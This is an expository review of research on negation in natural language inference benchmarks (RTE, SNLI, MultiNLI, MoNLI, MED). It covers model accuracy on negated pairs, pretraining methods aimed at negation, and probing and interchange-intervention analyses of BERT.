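"An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation" first measures how often sentences in RTE, SNLI and MultiNLI contain a negation, using a program that detects words such as "not" and "never" and parts of words such as the "im-" in "impossible". Negation appears in 23% to 30% of sentences in online reviews, conversations and books, and in about 9% of those in Wikipedia. It appears in 22.6% of sentences in MultiNLI, 7.2% in RTE and only 1.2% in SNLI, because SNLI is built from photo captions, which rarely mention what a photograph doesn't show.

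They then read 100 negated pairs from each dataset and called a negation *unimportant* if deleting it wouldn't change the label. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a man "with no shirt on" who performs with a baton, and the hypothesis is that a man is doing things with a baton. The label would be entailment even if he wore a shirt. In RTE, 76% of the negations were unimportant, compared with 52% in MultiNLI and 48% in SNLI.

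The share of unimportant negations depends heavily on the label. In neutral pairs, 93% of the negations in SNLI and 83% in MultiNLI were unimportant, compared with 24% in contradictions in both datasets. This may be why models had no trouble with negated pairs in the original development sets, since they could ignore the negation in neutral pairs and use it as a cue for contradiction in the contradictory ones. RoBERTa, trained on each dataset in turn, scored 91.7% on the negated pairs in SNLI and 91.6% on all pairs. On MultiNLI, it scored 88.0% on the negated pairs and 87.9% on all pairs.

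Hossain and colleagues also checked whether the negated phrase had a counterpart in the other sentence, and whether that counterpart was negated too. When a MultiNLI negation had a counterpart, it was also negated in 67% of the entailments and 3% of the contradictions. The samples are small, but a model would need this pattern in order to learn that one negation means contradiction and two mean entailment.

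### Adding "not" to 1,500 pairs

The new test is based on 500 pairs drawn at random from each of three datasets. Adding "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both gives three new pairs for each original, or 4,500 in total. Two annotators labeled each new pair independently, and a third person settled disagreements.

The table shows one SNLI pair at each step of the process. The last three columns give the predictions of the cue model, the model that ignores negation, and a model that predicts contradiction for one "not" and entailment for two.

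| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Cue model | Negation ignored | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people are working on computers. | Two people are near the computers. | entailment | entailment | entailment | entailment |
| Two people are not working on computers. | Two people are near the computers. | neutral | contradiction | entailment | contradiction |
| Two people are working on computers. | Two people are not near computers. | contradiction | contradiction | entailment | contradiction |
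| Two people are not working on computers. | Two people are not near computers. | neutral | contradiction | entailment | entailment |

The last pair is neutral because people can be near a computer without working on it. Swapping the premise and hypothesis would make it an entailment, since people who are not near a computer are not working on one.

Some original pairs are less informative. In one from MultiNLI, the premise is that a lot had been vacant, and the hypothesis repeats it. The counting rule correctly predicts all three new labels, which are contradiction, contradiction and entailment. In a pair from RTE, the premise is that Dr. Pridi was forced into exile and Field Marshal Pibul again assumed power, and the hypothesis is that Pibul was a field marshal. Adding "not" to "forced into exile" doesn't change Pibul's rank, so the premise still entails the hypothesis.

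Hossain and colleagues examined 100 of the new pairs from each dataset and found that 56% of the negations were still unimportant in RTE, 42% in SNLI and 43% in MultiNLI. The new pairs therefore test negation much more than the old ones, but negation decides the label in only about half of them.

The labels are also uneven. The new RTE pairs are 78.9% "no entailment". The SNLI pairs are 56.5% neutral, 27.0% contradiction and 16.5% entailment. The MultiNLI pairs are the most balanced, with 39.3% neutral, 35.9% contradiction and 24.8% entailment.

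### Scores on the new pairs

Hossain and colleagues trained the base versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on each original dataset, then tested them on that dataset's development set and on the new pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent. The scores of the cue model and the counting rule follow from the published label shares.

| | RTE, original | RTE, new | SNLI, original | SNLI, new | MultiNLI, original | MultiNLI, new |
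|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 75.8 | 62.5 | 91.6 | 51.9 | 87.9 | 66.7 |
| XLNet | 69.9 | 60.9 | 90.6 | 51.5 | 86.7 | 66.3 |
| BERT | 66.1 | 57.6 | 89.9 | 44.4 | 83.2 | 63.9 |
| Always the most common label | 52.7 | 78.9 | 33.8 | 56.5 | 35.5 | 39.3 |
| Cue model (always contradiction) | – | 78.9 | – | 27.0 | – | 35.9 |
| Counting rule | – | 68.5 | – | 31.7 | – | 44.0 |

All three models did much worse on the new pairs. On RTE and SNLI they scored below a program that always gives the most common label.

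Part of the gap on MultiNLI may come from annotators disagreeing about the labels. Cohen's κ, which measures how much two annotators agree beyond chance, was 0.85 for the RTE pairs, 0.81 for SNLI and 0.72 for MultiNLI. If each annotator used the labels in roughly the published proportions, a κ of 0.72 means that the two agreed on about 82% of the MultiNLI pairs. So 67% is a poor score, but 88% is probably too high a standard.

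### Which failure the scores reveal

The cue model would predict "contradiction" for every new pair, because they all contain a "not". The tested models did much better than that on SNLI and MultiNLI, so they can't have been predicting contradiction every time. Only 8% of the SNLI pairs with "not" in both sentences are contradictions, so the cue model would get only those right, while the tested models scored between 42% and 47%.

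The RTE results suggest that the models ignored negation. When only the hypothesis has a "not", 91% of the pairs are "no entailment" and 9% are entailments. BERT mislabeled 60.8% of these pairs. Even if it got every entailment wrong, it must have wrongly labeled at least 51.8% of the pairs as entailments. Relying on "not" as a cue can't explain those errors, because on RTE the cue favors "no entailment". The same calculation gives at least 46.8% for XLNet and 39.6% for RoBERTa. Since about half of the original RTE pairs are entailments, a model that ignored every "not" would answer "entailment" about half the time, much as BERT did.

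The way Hossain and colleagues chose the pairs may exaggerate this. They drew the originals from the training sets as well as the development sets, so a model may have trained on a pair and then been tested on a near copy with a different label. BERT went through the RTE training data 50 times, enough to memorize much of it, so some of its wrong entailment predictions could be labels it remembered from the original pairs.

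For SNLI and MultiNLI, we can't tell whether models used "not" as a cue or ignored it, because Hossain and colleagues published accuracy by the position of the "not" rather than by label. BERT scored 32.6% on SNLI pairs with a negated premise. A model relying on the cue would score 32.0% on those pairs. A model that ignored the negation would probably also score about a third, since it would be right on the originally neutral pairs, most of which stay neutral.

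### Training on the new pairs

Hossain and colleagues next added 70% of the new pairs (1,050 for each dataset) to the original training data, retrained the models and tested them on the remaining 450. Liu and colleagues used the same inoculation method on the tautologies, except that here the models trained on all the data together.

| Model | RTE, before → after | SNLI, before → after | MultiNLI, before → after |
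|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.4 → 88.2 | 52.0 → 75.3 | 64.0 → 67.3 |
| XLNet | 61.1 → 87.3 | 53.1 → 74.2 | 64.4 → 70.4 |
| BERT | 59.3 → 83.8 | 43.3 → 69.1 | 63.8 → 66.4 |

On SNLI, RoBERTa closed about 59% of the gap between the new and original pairs. On MultiNLI, the models gained 12 to 27 correct answers out of 450. Hossain and colleagues concluded that these models may be unable to learn how negation works in longer and more varied text.

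Training set size doesn't explain the difference, because the new pairs are a tiny fraction of the training data for both SNLI and MultiNLI, yet SNLI scores rose by more than 20 points. The uneven labels may explain some of it. A model that learned only to answer "neutral" more often when it found a "not" would gain on the SNLI pairs, where neutral is the majority, but much less on the MultiNLI pairs. For RTE, learning to answer "no entailment" would take a model from about 60% to about 79%, so only the last 5 to 9 points require better reading of negation. Results by label, or a test on pairs with balanced labels, would have shown how much of each gain came from the uneven labels.

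### Other language understanding tasks

Other tasks have this problem too. In *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022) repeated the count for eight datasets covering question answering, paraphrase, sentiment and other tasks. In seven of them, between 0.8% and 16% of sentences contain a negation. In the eighth, the Winograd Schema Challenge, a small test of what pronouns refer to, 26% do.

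Most of these negations are unimportant too. The unimportant share is 45% in CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life), 63% in SST-2 (movie reviews), over 95% in three other datasets, and 100% in two more, including the Winograd Schema Challenge.

RoBERTa's F1 score on pairs with a negation was at most a few hundredths below its score on pairs without one in most of the datasets. It was much lower on the pairs where the negation was important:

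| Dataset | Task | F1, unimportant negation | F1, important negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Answer a multiple-choice question | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| SST-2 | Judge whether a review is positive | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| QQP | Decide whether two questions mean the same | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| QNLI | Decide whether a text answers a question | 0.92 | 0.67 |

A model that ignored negation would show this pattern, with errors only where the negation matters. But the two columns come from different examples, and the ones with important negations may also be harder in other ways. The QNLI and QQP figures are imprecise because only about 20 important negations turned up in the QNLI validation data, and about 26 among the 1,000 QQP pairs that the researchers read.

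### Penalizing the wrong word

Pretraining, which comes before training on any particular task, hides some of the words in a text and adjusts BERT to make the hidden words more probable. This procedure doesn't directly penalize BERT for completing "The capital of Cuba is not ..." with "Havana", which it often does. If models ignore negation in NLI because pretraining gives them only a weak signal about it, a stronger signal during pretraining should help.

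Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, added such a signal. They took sentences from Wikipedia and negated them with grammatical rules, which a native speaker judged correct for 94 of 100 samples. "Humans have a rational soul" became "Humans do not have a rational soul." They then hid the word "soul" in the negated sentence and trained BERT to make it *less* probable, using a loss called *unlikelihood*:

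*L* = −log(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that BERT gives to the hidden word. With natural logarithms, the loss is 2.30 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.11 when *p* is 0.1.

Hosseini and colleagues put the original sentence in front of the negated one as a reference, which makes the negated one false in context. Without the reference, BERT has no general reason to avoid "improvements" in "He did not advocate navigational improvements on the Sangamon River", because the sentence is true of most people. In other examples the second sentence was an exact copy of the first, and the researchers trained BERT to keep the probabilities it had before the extra training, so that it wouldn't simply avoid repeating words.

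They tested the resulting model on LAMA, a set of factual statements with a blank to fill in, and on a negated version of it. On the worst of the four parts, BERT had given the original answer to 21.4% of the negated statements, and this fell to 11.9%. The average fell from about 9% to 4%. Its accuracy on the ordinary statements hardly changed. For "iOS is not developed by ...", its first choice changed from Apple to Microsoft.

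A model can easily avoid the original answer, though. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) point out that a model could reach an error rate of zero by answering at random whenever it finds a negation. After "Charles Nodier did not die in ...", the retrained BERT's top predictions were "vain", "error" and "doubt".

On the pairs that Hossain and colleagues wrote, the improvement was large for RTE, from 65.5% to 74.5%, but small for SNLI, from 44.2% to 46.0%, and MultiNLI, from 60.6% to 60.9%. Hosseini and colleagues show sample predictions, including an RTE pair whose premise is that a prosecutor told the court an incident had distressed a child and whose hypothesis is that the prosecutor did not tell the court this. Ordinary BERT wrongly answered "entailment", and the retrained model answered correctly. In another pair, on whether the Beatles used Moog's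 synthesizer, ordinary BERT was right and the retrained model answered as if the "not" were absent.

Hosseini and colleagues suspected that training on hundreds of thousands of SNLI or MultiNLI pairs had overwritten what the model had learned about negation. To prevent this, they kept using the unlikelihood loss during MultiNLI training. The score on the negated pairs was 60.2%, no better than before. With the larger version of BERT, the method also gave a useful gain on negated LAMA only at a learning rate that lowered accuracy on the ordinary statements.

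### Predicting the next sentence

Singh, Kumar and Sridhar (2023), in *NLMs*, and Rezaei and Blanco instead built the signal from consecutive sentences. Rezaei and Blanco used two tasks and also combined them. An example pair is "The computer screen stayed blank" and "It didn't display any images."

- In **next sentence polarity prediction**, the model receives only the first sentence and predicts whether the next one contains a negation. Here the answer is yes.
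- In their version of **next sentence prediction**, the model receives both sentences and judges whether the second really follows the first. The false examples are real continuations whose polarity the program has reversed, such as "It displayed some images." The program adds a negation half the time and removes one half the time.

The second task is closer to inference, since the model must work out how a negation affects the fit between two sentences. In the first task, the model never receives the sentence whose negation it has to predict.

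Singh and colleagues trained BERT to fill in blanks and to tell a real second sentence from a negated copy, but they only added negations and never removed them. The table gives the base version of BERT's percentage accuracy on the negated pairs before and after each kind of extra training.

| Extra training | RTE | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood with a reference (Hosseini and colleagues) | 65.5 → 74.5 | 44.2 → 46.0 | 60.6 → 60.9 |
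| Blanks and negated second sentences (Singh and colleagues) | 57.6 → 71.1 | 44.4 → 44.8 | 63.9 → 63.8 |
| Next sentence polarity prediction (Rezaei and Blanco) | 52.7 → 60.7 | 44.8 → 50.9 | 63.5 → 63.8 |
| Next sentence prediction (Rezaei and Blanco) | 52.7 → 74.5 | 44.8 → 47.4 | 63.5 → 65.0 |
| Always the most common label | 78.9 | 56.5 | 39.3 |

Every method raised the RTE score by 8 points or more, but none reached the 78.9% scored by always answering "no entailment". Three papers that tested the same base version of BERT on the same RTE pairs reported starting scores of 52.7%, 57.6% and 65.5%, although their SNLI scores agree to within a point.

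Rezaei and Blanco report that next sentence prediction raised the score of BERT-large on the negated RTE pairs from 53.4% to 78.9%. Its new scores were 80.2% on pairs with "not" in the premise, 91.0% on pairs with it in the hypothesis and 65.6% on pairs with it in both. These are exactly the shares of "no entailment" pairs in the three groups, so the model almost certainly answered "no entailment" to all 1,500 pairs. The 25-point gain then reflects a switch from ignoring the "not" to following it as a cue, which the two-label dataset rewards, rather than progress in understanding negation.

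The results of Singh and colleagues may partly reflect the same effect. Their training raised BERT's accuracy on RTE pairs with a negated hypothesis from 39.2% to 84.6%, but lowered it from 68.4% to 56.0% on pairs with both sentences negated. A model that had learned what "not" does should have improved on both kinds of pairs.

RoBERTa-large is an exception. It beat the constant answer on the negated RTE pairs both with no extra training (84.7%) and after extra training on next sentence prediction (87.2%). On SNLI and MultiNLI, the extra training changed its scores by half a point or less.

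The methods did help on question answering. For the CondaQA test, people rewrote passages containing a negation, for instance by removing the negation or changing its scope, and asked the same question about each version. Next sentence prediction raised the score of RoBERTa's base version from 48.2% to 57.3%. The share of questions that the model answered correctly for all versions of a passage rose from 2.4% to 17.6%. Giving the same answer every time can't easily explain that rise, because the right answer often changes between versions.

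### "Unable" compared with "not"

English also negates inside words, as in "unable", "careless" and "impossible", and with phrases such as "no longer". Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, asked which kind of negation helps most in extra pretraining. They collected 1.8 million examples from Wikipedia for next sentence polarity prediction, split equally among negation inside words (167 words), single words (36) and phrases (11). They trained separate copies of each model on each kind.

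On CondaQA, negation inside words helped most. It raised RoBERTa-large from 54.1% to 68.0%, compared with 65.2% for single-word negation and 65.4% for negation in phrases. The order was similar for BERT-large and two small Llama models, but they gained at most 3.3 points. Tan and Blanco think models already handle "not" fairly well and have more to learn about other forms of negation.

Two of their own controls weaken this conclusion. One replaced the negation task with ordinary next sentence prediction on text without negation. RoBERTa still rose to 63.9%, achieving about 70% of its best gain, so most of its improvement needed no negation signal. The same control lowered the other three models' scores. The second control used only the six most frequent negations of each kind, with equal numbers of examples. Negation inside words still came first, but its lead over single-word negation in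 RoBERTa shrank from 2.8 points to 0.3. The original lead may have come largely from the greater variety of words.

The starting score also matters. Rezaei and Blanco had measured 64.9% on CondaQA for the same RoBERTa model without extra training, almost 11 points above Tan and Blanco's starting score. With polarity prediction on only "not", "n't" and "never", Rezaei and Blanco reached 67.3%.

After training BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI, Tan and Blanco tested them on two entailment sets other than the pairs of Hossain and colleagues. One is the negated part of MoNLI, in which negation reverses entailment, as with "dance" and "move". The other is ScoNe, whose pairs vary whether the negation covers the word that decides the label. On MoNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 6.0% to 14.0% after training on negation inside words, to 7.0% after training on single-word negation and to 21.5% after training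 on negation in phrases. Chance is 50% with two labels, so RoBERTa was still applying the wrong rule to most pairs. On ScoNe, training on negation inside words lowered RoBERTa's score from 64.4% to 61.7%, and the other two kinds left it about the same. The advantage over "not" therefore doesn't carry over reliably to entailment.

### Is the signal in ordinary text too weak?

Results on fill-in-the-blank tests support the idea that pretraining teaches too little about negation. Training on a few tens of thousands of altered sentences, none of them from LAMA, more than halved BERT's errors on negated LAMA. If the same weakness caused the failures in NLI, the improvement should have carried over to all three entailment sets, but it did so clearly only on RTE, where always giving the same answer scores higher than nearly every improved model.

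Another explanation is that the NLI data is at fault. Only 1.2% of SNLI's sentences contain a negation, so training on them does little to make a model use what it has already learned about "not". The retraining results fit this explanation, since 1,050 extra pairs improved the SNLI scores far more than any kind of extra pretraining did. It also fits Tan and Blanco's passing report that BERT-large, with no negation pretraining, scored 62.8% on ScoNe after training on SNLI, but between 93.5% and 98.5% on each of ScoNe's six parts after training on ScoNe's own 6,012 examples. What BERT had learned from ordinary text was enough for it to learn that task, though it may have learned only a narrow rule for ScoNe's sentences, as the networks trained on one tautology probably did.

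Forgetting during NLI training could also hide a real gain from pretraining. Hosseini and colleagues made the only attempt to prevent this forgetting. It failed, but they tried only one recipe on one dataset.

MultiNLI is the hardest case for all of these accounts. Negation is common in it, appearing in nearly a quarter of its sentences. Extra pretraining changed BERT's score on MultiNLI's negated pairs by less than two points, and training on new pairs added only 3 to 6. Doubtful labels probably account for some of the remaining errors. Counting the wrong answers by label would show whether the rest are false contradictions or ignored negations, and so whether MultiNLI's negation cue is part of the cause.

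## Negation that reverses entailment: the MoNLI experiments

A model's score on the rewritten benchmark pairs seldom shows whether it followed "not" as a cue or ignored it, partly because about half of the negations in those pairs don't affect the label. Geiger and colleagues built a smaller dataset, Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), in which the negation always matters. It tests entailment reversal, as with "dance" and "move". The two sentences in each pair differ by a single noun, so the label depends only on which noun is broader and whether a "not" covers it. They measured how well models label these pairs, then changed the internal states of one model to see how it reaches its answers.

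### Changing one noun

Geiger and colleagues picked nouns from sentences in the SNLI training set. For each noun, they used WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, to find broader words (*hypernyms*) and narrower words (*hyponyms*). They kept a word as a replacement for the noun only if it also occurs in the SNLI training data and the new sentence makes sense.

Each replacement gives two pairs, because either sentence can be the premise. For example, replacing "plants" with "flowers", a kind of plant, changes the SNLI sentence "The three children are not holding plants" to "The three children are not holding flowers." The table shows both directions, with and without "not", and gives the answers from the cue model, from a model that ignores negation, and from the counting rule.

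| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Cue model | Negation ignored | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not holding plants | not holding flowers | entailment | contradiction | neutral | entailment |
| not holding flowers | not holding plants | neutral | contradiction | entailment | entailment |
| holding plants | holding flowers | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| holding flowers | holding plants | entailment | entailment | entailment | entailment |

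Every replacement yields one entailment pair and one neutral pair, so the two labels are balanced and the dataset has no contradictions. The researchers made all the pairs by hand, dropped unnatural sentences and corrected spelling and grammar. Of the resulting 2,678 pairs, 1,476 have no negation and 1,202 have a "not" whose scope includes the replaced noun.

The sentences and words come from SNLI, so a model trained on SNLI can't fail because of unfamiliar vocabulary or sentence structure. The pairs without "not" are a control that tests whether a model has learned that flowers are plants, which it must do before it can reverse the relation.

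### Almost every answer wrong

Geiger and colleagues trained four models on SNLI and tested them on MoNLI without further training. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is 100 minus the accuracy on the pairs without "not". A model that ignored negation would score roughly this on the negated pairs, because adding "not" changes the correct answer.

| Model | SNLI | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" | Expected if "not" is ignored |
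|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.9 | 64.6 | 22.9 | 35.4 |
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 73.2 | 37.9 | 26.8 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 | 13.4 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 | 5.6 |

BERT labeled about 26 of the 1,202 negated pairs correctly, while guessing would have got about 600 right. To be wrong this consistently, it had to distinguish the broader noun from the narrower one and then label the pairs as if the "not" were absent.

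Cue errors can't produce such a score if the test counts "contradiction" as "does not follow". The cue model would answer "contradiction" to every negated pair and score 50%, because it would be right on the neutral half and wrong on the entailed half. The counting rule would also score 50%, because it answers "entailment" to every pair with two negations. BERT got only 26 answers right, so it labeled at least 575 of the 601 neutral pairs as entailments, which a learned link between "not" and contradiction doesn't explain.

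The argument depends on how "contradiction" answers are scored. If "contradiction" counted as a wrong answer for a neutral pair, the cue model would score zero, and BERT's 2.2% could come from either relying on the cue or ignoring negation. Geiger and colleagues treat MoNLI as a two-label task with chance at 50%, which implies that they merged "contradiction" with "neutral", but they don't report how often each model answered "contradiction".

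ESIM fits the explanation less well. It handled the nouns almost as well as BERT did but scored 39.4% on the negated pairs, 26 points more than it would have scored by ignoring every "not". The "not" must have changed some of its answers, though seldom in a way that reflects the reversal.

### What the training data lacked

Only 38 of SNLI's roughly 550,000 training pairs have a negation in both sentences. Ignoring "not" whenever it occurs in both sentences would therefore lower a model's training accuracy by at most 0.007 percentage points, so training on SNLI provides almost no evidence that this rule is wrong.

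About 18,000 MultiNLI pairs (4%) have a negation in both sentences, so adding MultiNLI to the training data should have helped. But when Geiger and colleagues trained their models on SNLI and MultiNLI together, the MoNLI scores barely changed. By itself, this result would suggest that the models can't learn the reversal, however much negation they train on.

But most of those 18,000 pairs may not involve entailment reversal. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, found only 77 examples of this reversal, which MoNLI tests, in the MultiNLI training set. One has the premise "No racin' on the Range" and the hypothesis "No horse racing is allowed on the Range". About 1,700 pairs have "no" or "never" in both sentences, but few of them replace a broad term with a narrower one.

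Yanaka and colleagues also built a broader test of the same ability, the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED). They underlined a phrase in a sentence and asked crowd workers to make it more specific, then derived the label from the grammar. Three other workers judged each pair, and the researchers kept only those where all three agreed with the derived label. They added examples from linguistics papers and older test sets, for a total of 5,382 pairs. In 3,270 of these, the changed phrase is in a position where entailment reverses. Many words besides "not" create such positions, including "few", "without" and "if". For example, "Tom hardly ever listens to music" entails "Tom hardly ever listens to rock 'n' roll".

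BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 82.7% on MED's pairs without reversal and 22.8% on those with it. MED explicitly counts "contradiction" as non-entailment, so the doubt about MoNLI's scoring doesn't apply here. A cue model that answered "contradiction" to every reversed pair would score 36.6%, because 1,198 of those pairs aren't entailments. Even if all of the roughly 746 reversed pairs BERT got right were non-entailments, it wrongly labeled at least 450 others as entailments.

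A small edit to some of the hardest pairs gives more direct evidence that BERT ignored the reversing word. All the models Yanaka and colleagues tested failed on the same 394 pairs, and 148 of these depend on the word "few". In one pair, the premise that few of the books had typical or marginal readers entails that few of them had some typical readers. The researchers replaced "few" with "a few", which doesn't reverse entailment, and in another version deleted "few" entirely. BERT gave the same answers to both versions as to the original pairs.

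### Learning the reversal from a thousand pairs

To find out whether the models could learn the reversal from suitable examples, Geiger and colleagues trained them further on part of the negated half of MoNLI and tested them on the rest. The choice of test pairs is important because a random split can put the same two nouns in both parts. A model could then pass the test by memorizing that "plants" followed by "flowers" is an entailment when there is a "not", without working out any relation between the nouns.

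They therefore split the pairs by noun, so that no noun changed in the test set is also changed in the training set. The training set has 1,002 pairs, built around broad nouns such as "person", "instrument", "food" and "tree". The test set has 200 pairs, built around "dog", "building", "ball", "car", "mammal" and "animal".

This *systematic generalization* test measures whether a model can combine two things it has learned separately, here the relation between two nouns and the effect of "not". BERT and ESIM had already learned most of the relations, as their scores on the pairs without "not" show. The extra training included the same relations under "not", but with other nouns. Geiger and colleagues call such a test hard but fair.

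They used inoculation, the method that Liu and colleagues applied to the tautologies, to choose the amount of extra training. They kept the version of each model whose scores on SNLI and the negated test pairs had the highest average, so the scores below are slightly inflated.

| Model | SNLI, before → after | Negated pairs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.9 → 65.9 | 22.9 → 95.5 |
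| BiLSTM | 81.6 → 74.6 | 37.9 → 93.5 |
| ESIM | 87.9 → 56.9 | 39.4 → 96.2 |
| BERT | 90.8 → 90.5 | 2.2 → 90.0 |

All four models scored at least 90% on nouns that had not appeared under "not" in the extra training. BERT learned the new pairs and kept its accuracy on SNLI, so at least for BERT, the original failure came from a gap in the training data.

The test is narrow, though. "Dog" and "building" account for 152 of the 200 test pairs, so a model that handled only these two nouns well would score about 76%, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

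Success on the negated pairs alone doesn't show that a model uses the "not". Every pair in the extra training has one, so a model can succeed by learning that the hypothesis follows whenever its noun is the narrower one. That rule is wrong for sentences without negation, where the hypothesis follows when its noun is the broader one.

The SNLI scores help rule out the possibility that BERT learned to reverse the relation everywhere. Entailed hypotheses in SNLI often replace a word with a more general one such as "animal", so a model that did this would get many of those pairs wrong. BERT lost only 0.3 points. ESIM lost 31, which fits reversing the relation regardless of "not", although it could also have forgotten other things. Testing the retrained models on the MoNLI pairs without "not" would have shown whether they reversed the relation there too.

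Yanaka and colleagues observed this kind of overcorrection. As they trained BERT on more examples with entailment reversal and none without it, its accuracy improved on examples with reversal and fell on those without. Training only on examples without reversal had the opposite effect.

### Without pretraining

Geiger and colleagues also trained ESIM and BERT only on the negated MoNLI pairs, without first training them on SNLI. Both models did slightly better than with SNLI training, scoring 98.0% (ESIM) and 96.7% (BERT). ESIM still started with GloVe word representations, which are derived from how often words occur near each other in ordinary text, and BERT still had its usual pretraining.

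Without these, accuracy fell to 35.5% for ESIM and 62.3% for BERT. We should expect this drop because the data are split by noun. If the word "poodle" appears only in the test set, a network can't learn from training pairs about fruit and boats that poodles are dogs.

The result suggests that pretraining on plain text already teaches models a good deal about which nouns are broader, and that the extra training teaches them how to use that knowledge. Geiger and colleagues took BERT's 62.3% as a sign of artifacts in MoNLI, since a model that knows no word relations should score about 50%. ESIM's 35.5% also suggests artifacts, because a model guessing on 200 pairs would rarely score that low. ESIM probably learned a pattern in the training nouns that was misleading for the test nouns.

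### An algorithm for comparison

A model can pass a generalization test by many routes, and Geiger and colleagues considered their behavioral results only weak evidence that any of the models works out the relation between the nouns. They wrote down the simplest procedure that labels every MoNLI pair correctly and asked whether BERT does the same thing internally. They call the procedure INFER. It has four lines:

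1. Find the relation between the changed noun in the premise and the one in the hypothesis, and store it in a variable called *lexrel*. The relation is either "narrower to broader" or "broader to narrower".
2. Check whether the pair contains "not".
3. If it does, return the reverse of *lexrel*.
4. Otherwise, return *lexrel* unchanged.

If INFER's final output is "narrower to broader", the label is entailment, and if it is "broader to narrower", the label is neutral. For the premise "The children are not holding plants" and the hypothesis "The children are not holding flowers", line 1 stores "broader to narrower". Line 2 finds the "not" and line 3 reverses the relation, so the output is entailment. Without the "not", INFER would skip to line 4 and return neutral.

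If BERT follows INFER, some part of its internal state should correspond to the variable in line 1. That part should hold the relation between the nouns separately from the final label, and later parts of the computation should use that relation.

### Reading the relation with probes

BERT turns each word of its input into a vector of 768 numbers and revises that vector in 12 successive layers. Geiger and colleagues studied the BERT model that had been trained on SNLI and then on the negated pairs. In each layer, they looked at the vectors for the changed noun in the premise, the changed noun in the hypothesis, and the marker at the start of the input that BERT uses for its final answer. That gave 36 places where BERT could store the relation.

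At each place they trained two probes, one to recover *lexrel* and one to recover the final output of INFER. To check that the probes weren't just memorizing examples, they trained the same kind of classifier on randomly assigned labels. If a probe does well on the real labels and poorly on the random ones, the information is probably in the vector.

The probes recovered *lexrel*, the relation between the nouns, well everywhere except at the start marker in the first two layers. They recovered the final output everywhere except at the start marker in the first four layers. In layers 3 and 4, the start marker therefore seems to carry the relation but not yet the answer. This matches the order in which INFER computes them.

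Geiger and colleagues interpreted this result cautiously, because a probe can detect information in a vector that BERT never uses. Their control is also fairly lenient. It assigns each sentence pair its own random label, so recognizing the nouns doesn't help a probe predict the random labels, but it can help with the real ones. This is because the same two nouns in the same order always have the same relation. A high score could therefore mean that the vector identifies "flowers" and "plants" without representing that one is broader.

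Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, used a stricter design to study models with no special training on negation. They put noun pairs, many of them from MoNLI, into sentence frames such as "I did not eat any ___ for breakfast", and trained probes to detect whether the frame reverses entailment. No frame or noun pair appeared in both the training and test data. In the control, all sentences with the same frame shared one random label, which exposes a probe that only memorizes frames.

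Large models trained only on MultiNLI had vectors that carried little information about whether the frame reverses entailment, and the models did poorly on test pairs that depend on it. Both the vectors and the results on these pairs improved after further training on HELP, an automatically generated dataset of about 36,000 examples, most of which involve reversal.

Joshi and colleagues' probes, by contrast, could usually detect negation words in a RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI. The two studies used different models and probes, but together they suggest that training on MultiNLI produces models that detect "not" without computing its effect on the surrounding words.

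Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, edited inputs to test whether models use a frame's effect on entailment. They kept the nouns and replaced the frame, either with one that had the opposite effect, which should change the label, or with one that had the same effect, which should not. The results confirmed a bias toward treating every frame as if it did not reverse entailment, and toward ignoring negation markers. Models with similar benchmark scores sometimes behaved very differently on these edits.

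### Swapping internal states

To test whether BERT uses the relation, Geiger and colleagues performed *interchange interventions*. They ran BERT on one pair but replaced one of its vectors with the vector it had produced at the same point in the computation for another pair. The rest of the computation then ran as usual.

Suppose *i* is the pair that BERT is labeling, *j* is the pair that supplies the new vector, and *L* is the place where the swap happens. Write BERT<sub>L(i)→L(j)</sub>(*i*) for the answer after the swap. The same experiment on INFER is easy to work out, because its only variable is *lexrel*. If *i* and *j* have the same relation, replacing one value with the other changes nothing, and the output is still INFER(*i*). If the relations differ, the output is the reverse of INFER(*i*). If BERT stores *lexrel* at *L* and uses it as INFER does, then

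INFER<sub>lexrel(i)→lexrel(j)</sub>(*i*) = BERT<sub>L(i)→L(j)</sub>(*i*)

for every choice of *i* and *j*.

In Geiger and colleagues' example, pair *i* contains a "not", with "trees" in the premise and "elms" in the hypothesis. The relation is "broader to narrower", the "not" reverses it, and the label is entailment. Pair *j* has "pugs" in the premise and "dogs" in the hypothesis, so its relation is "narrower to broader". BERT then processes pair *i* with a vector from pair *j*. If the vector stores the relation, the remaining layers combine "narrower to broader" with the "not", and the answer should change from entailment to neutral. If the answer doesn't change, the relation must be stored elsewhere.

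Testing every pair of the 2,678 examples at all 36 places would have taken more than 250 million swaps, so Geiger and colleagues ran a random sample of swaps at each place and picked the most promising one, the hypothesis's changed noun in layer 3. There they tested every pair, about 7 million swaps.

The equation did not hold for all of MoNLI, so they searched for subsets in which it did. They drew a graph with one node per example and connected two examples if the swaps between them gave the answers that INFER predicts. If every example in a group is connected to every other, BERT and INFER respond in the same way to swaps within that group. The group must also contain both relations, since otherwise a vector with no effect on the answer would pass. Finding the largest such group is computationally intractable, so they used a simple search that repeatedly removes the least connected example.

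The search found four groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. In the largest, all 9,506 swaps between different examples gave the predicted answer. If each pair of examples had an independent 50% chance of matching, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would be below 10<sup>−8</sup>.

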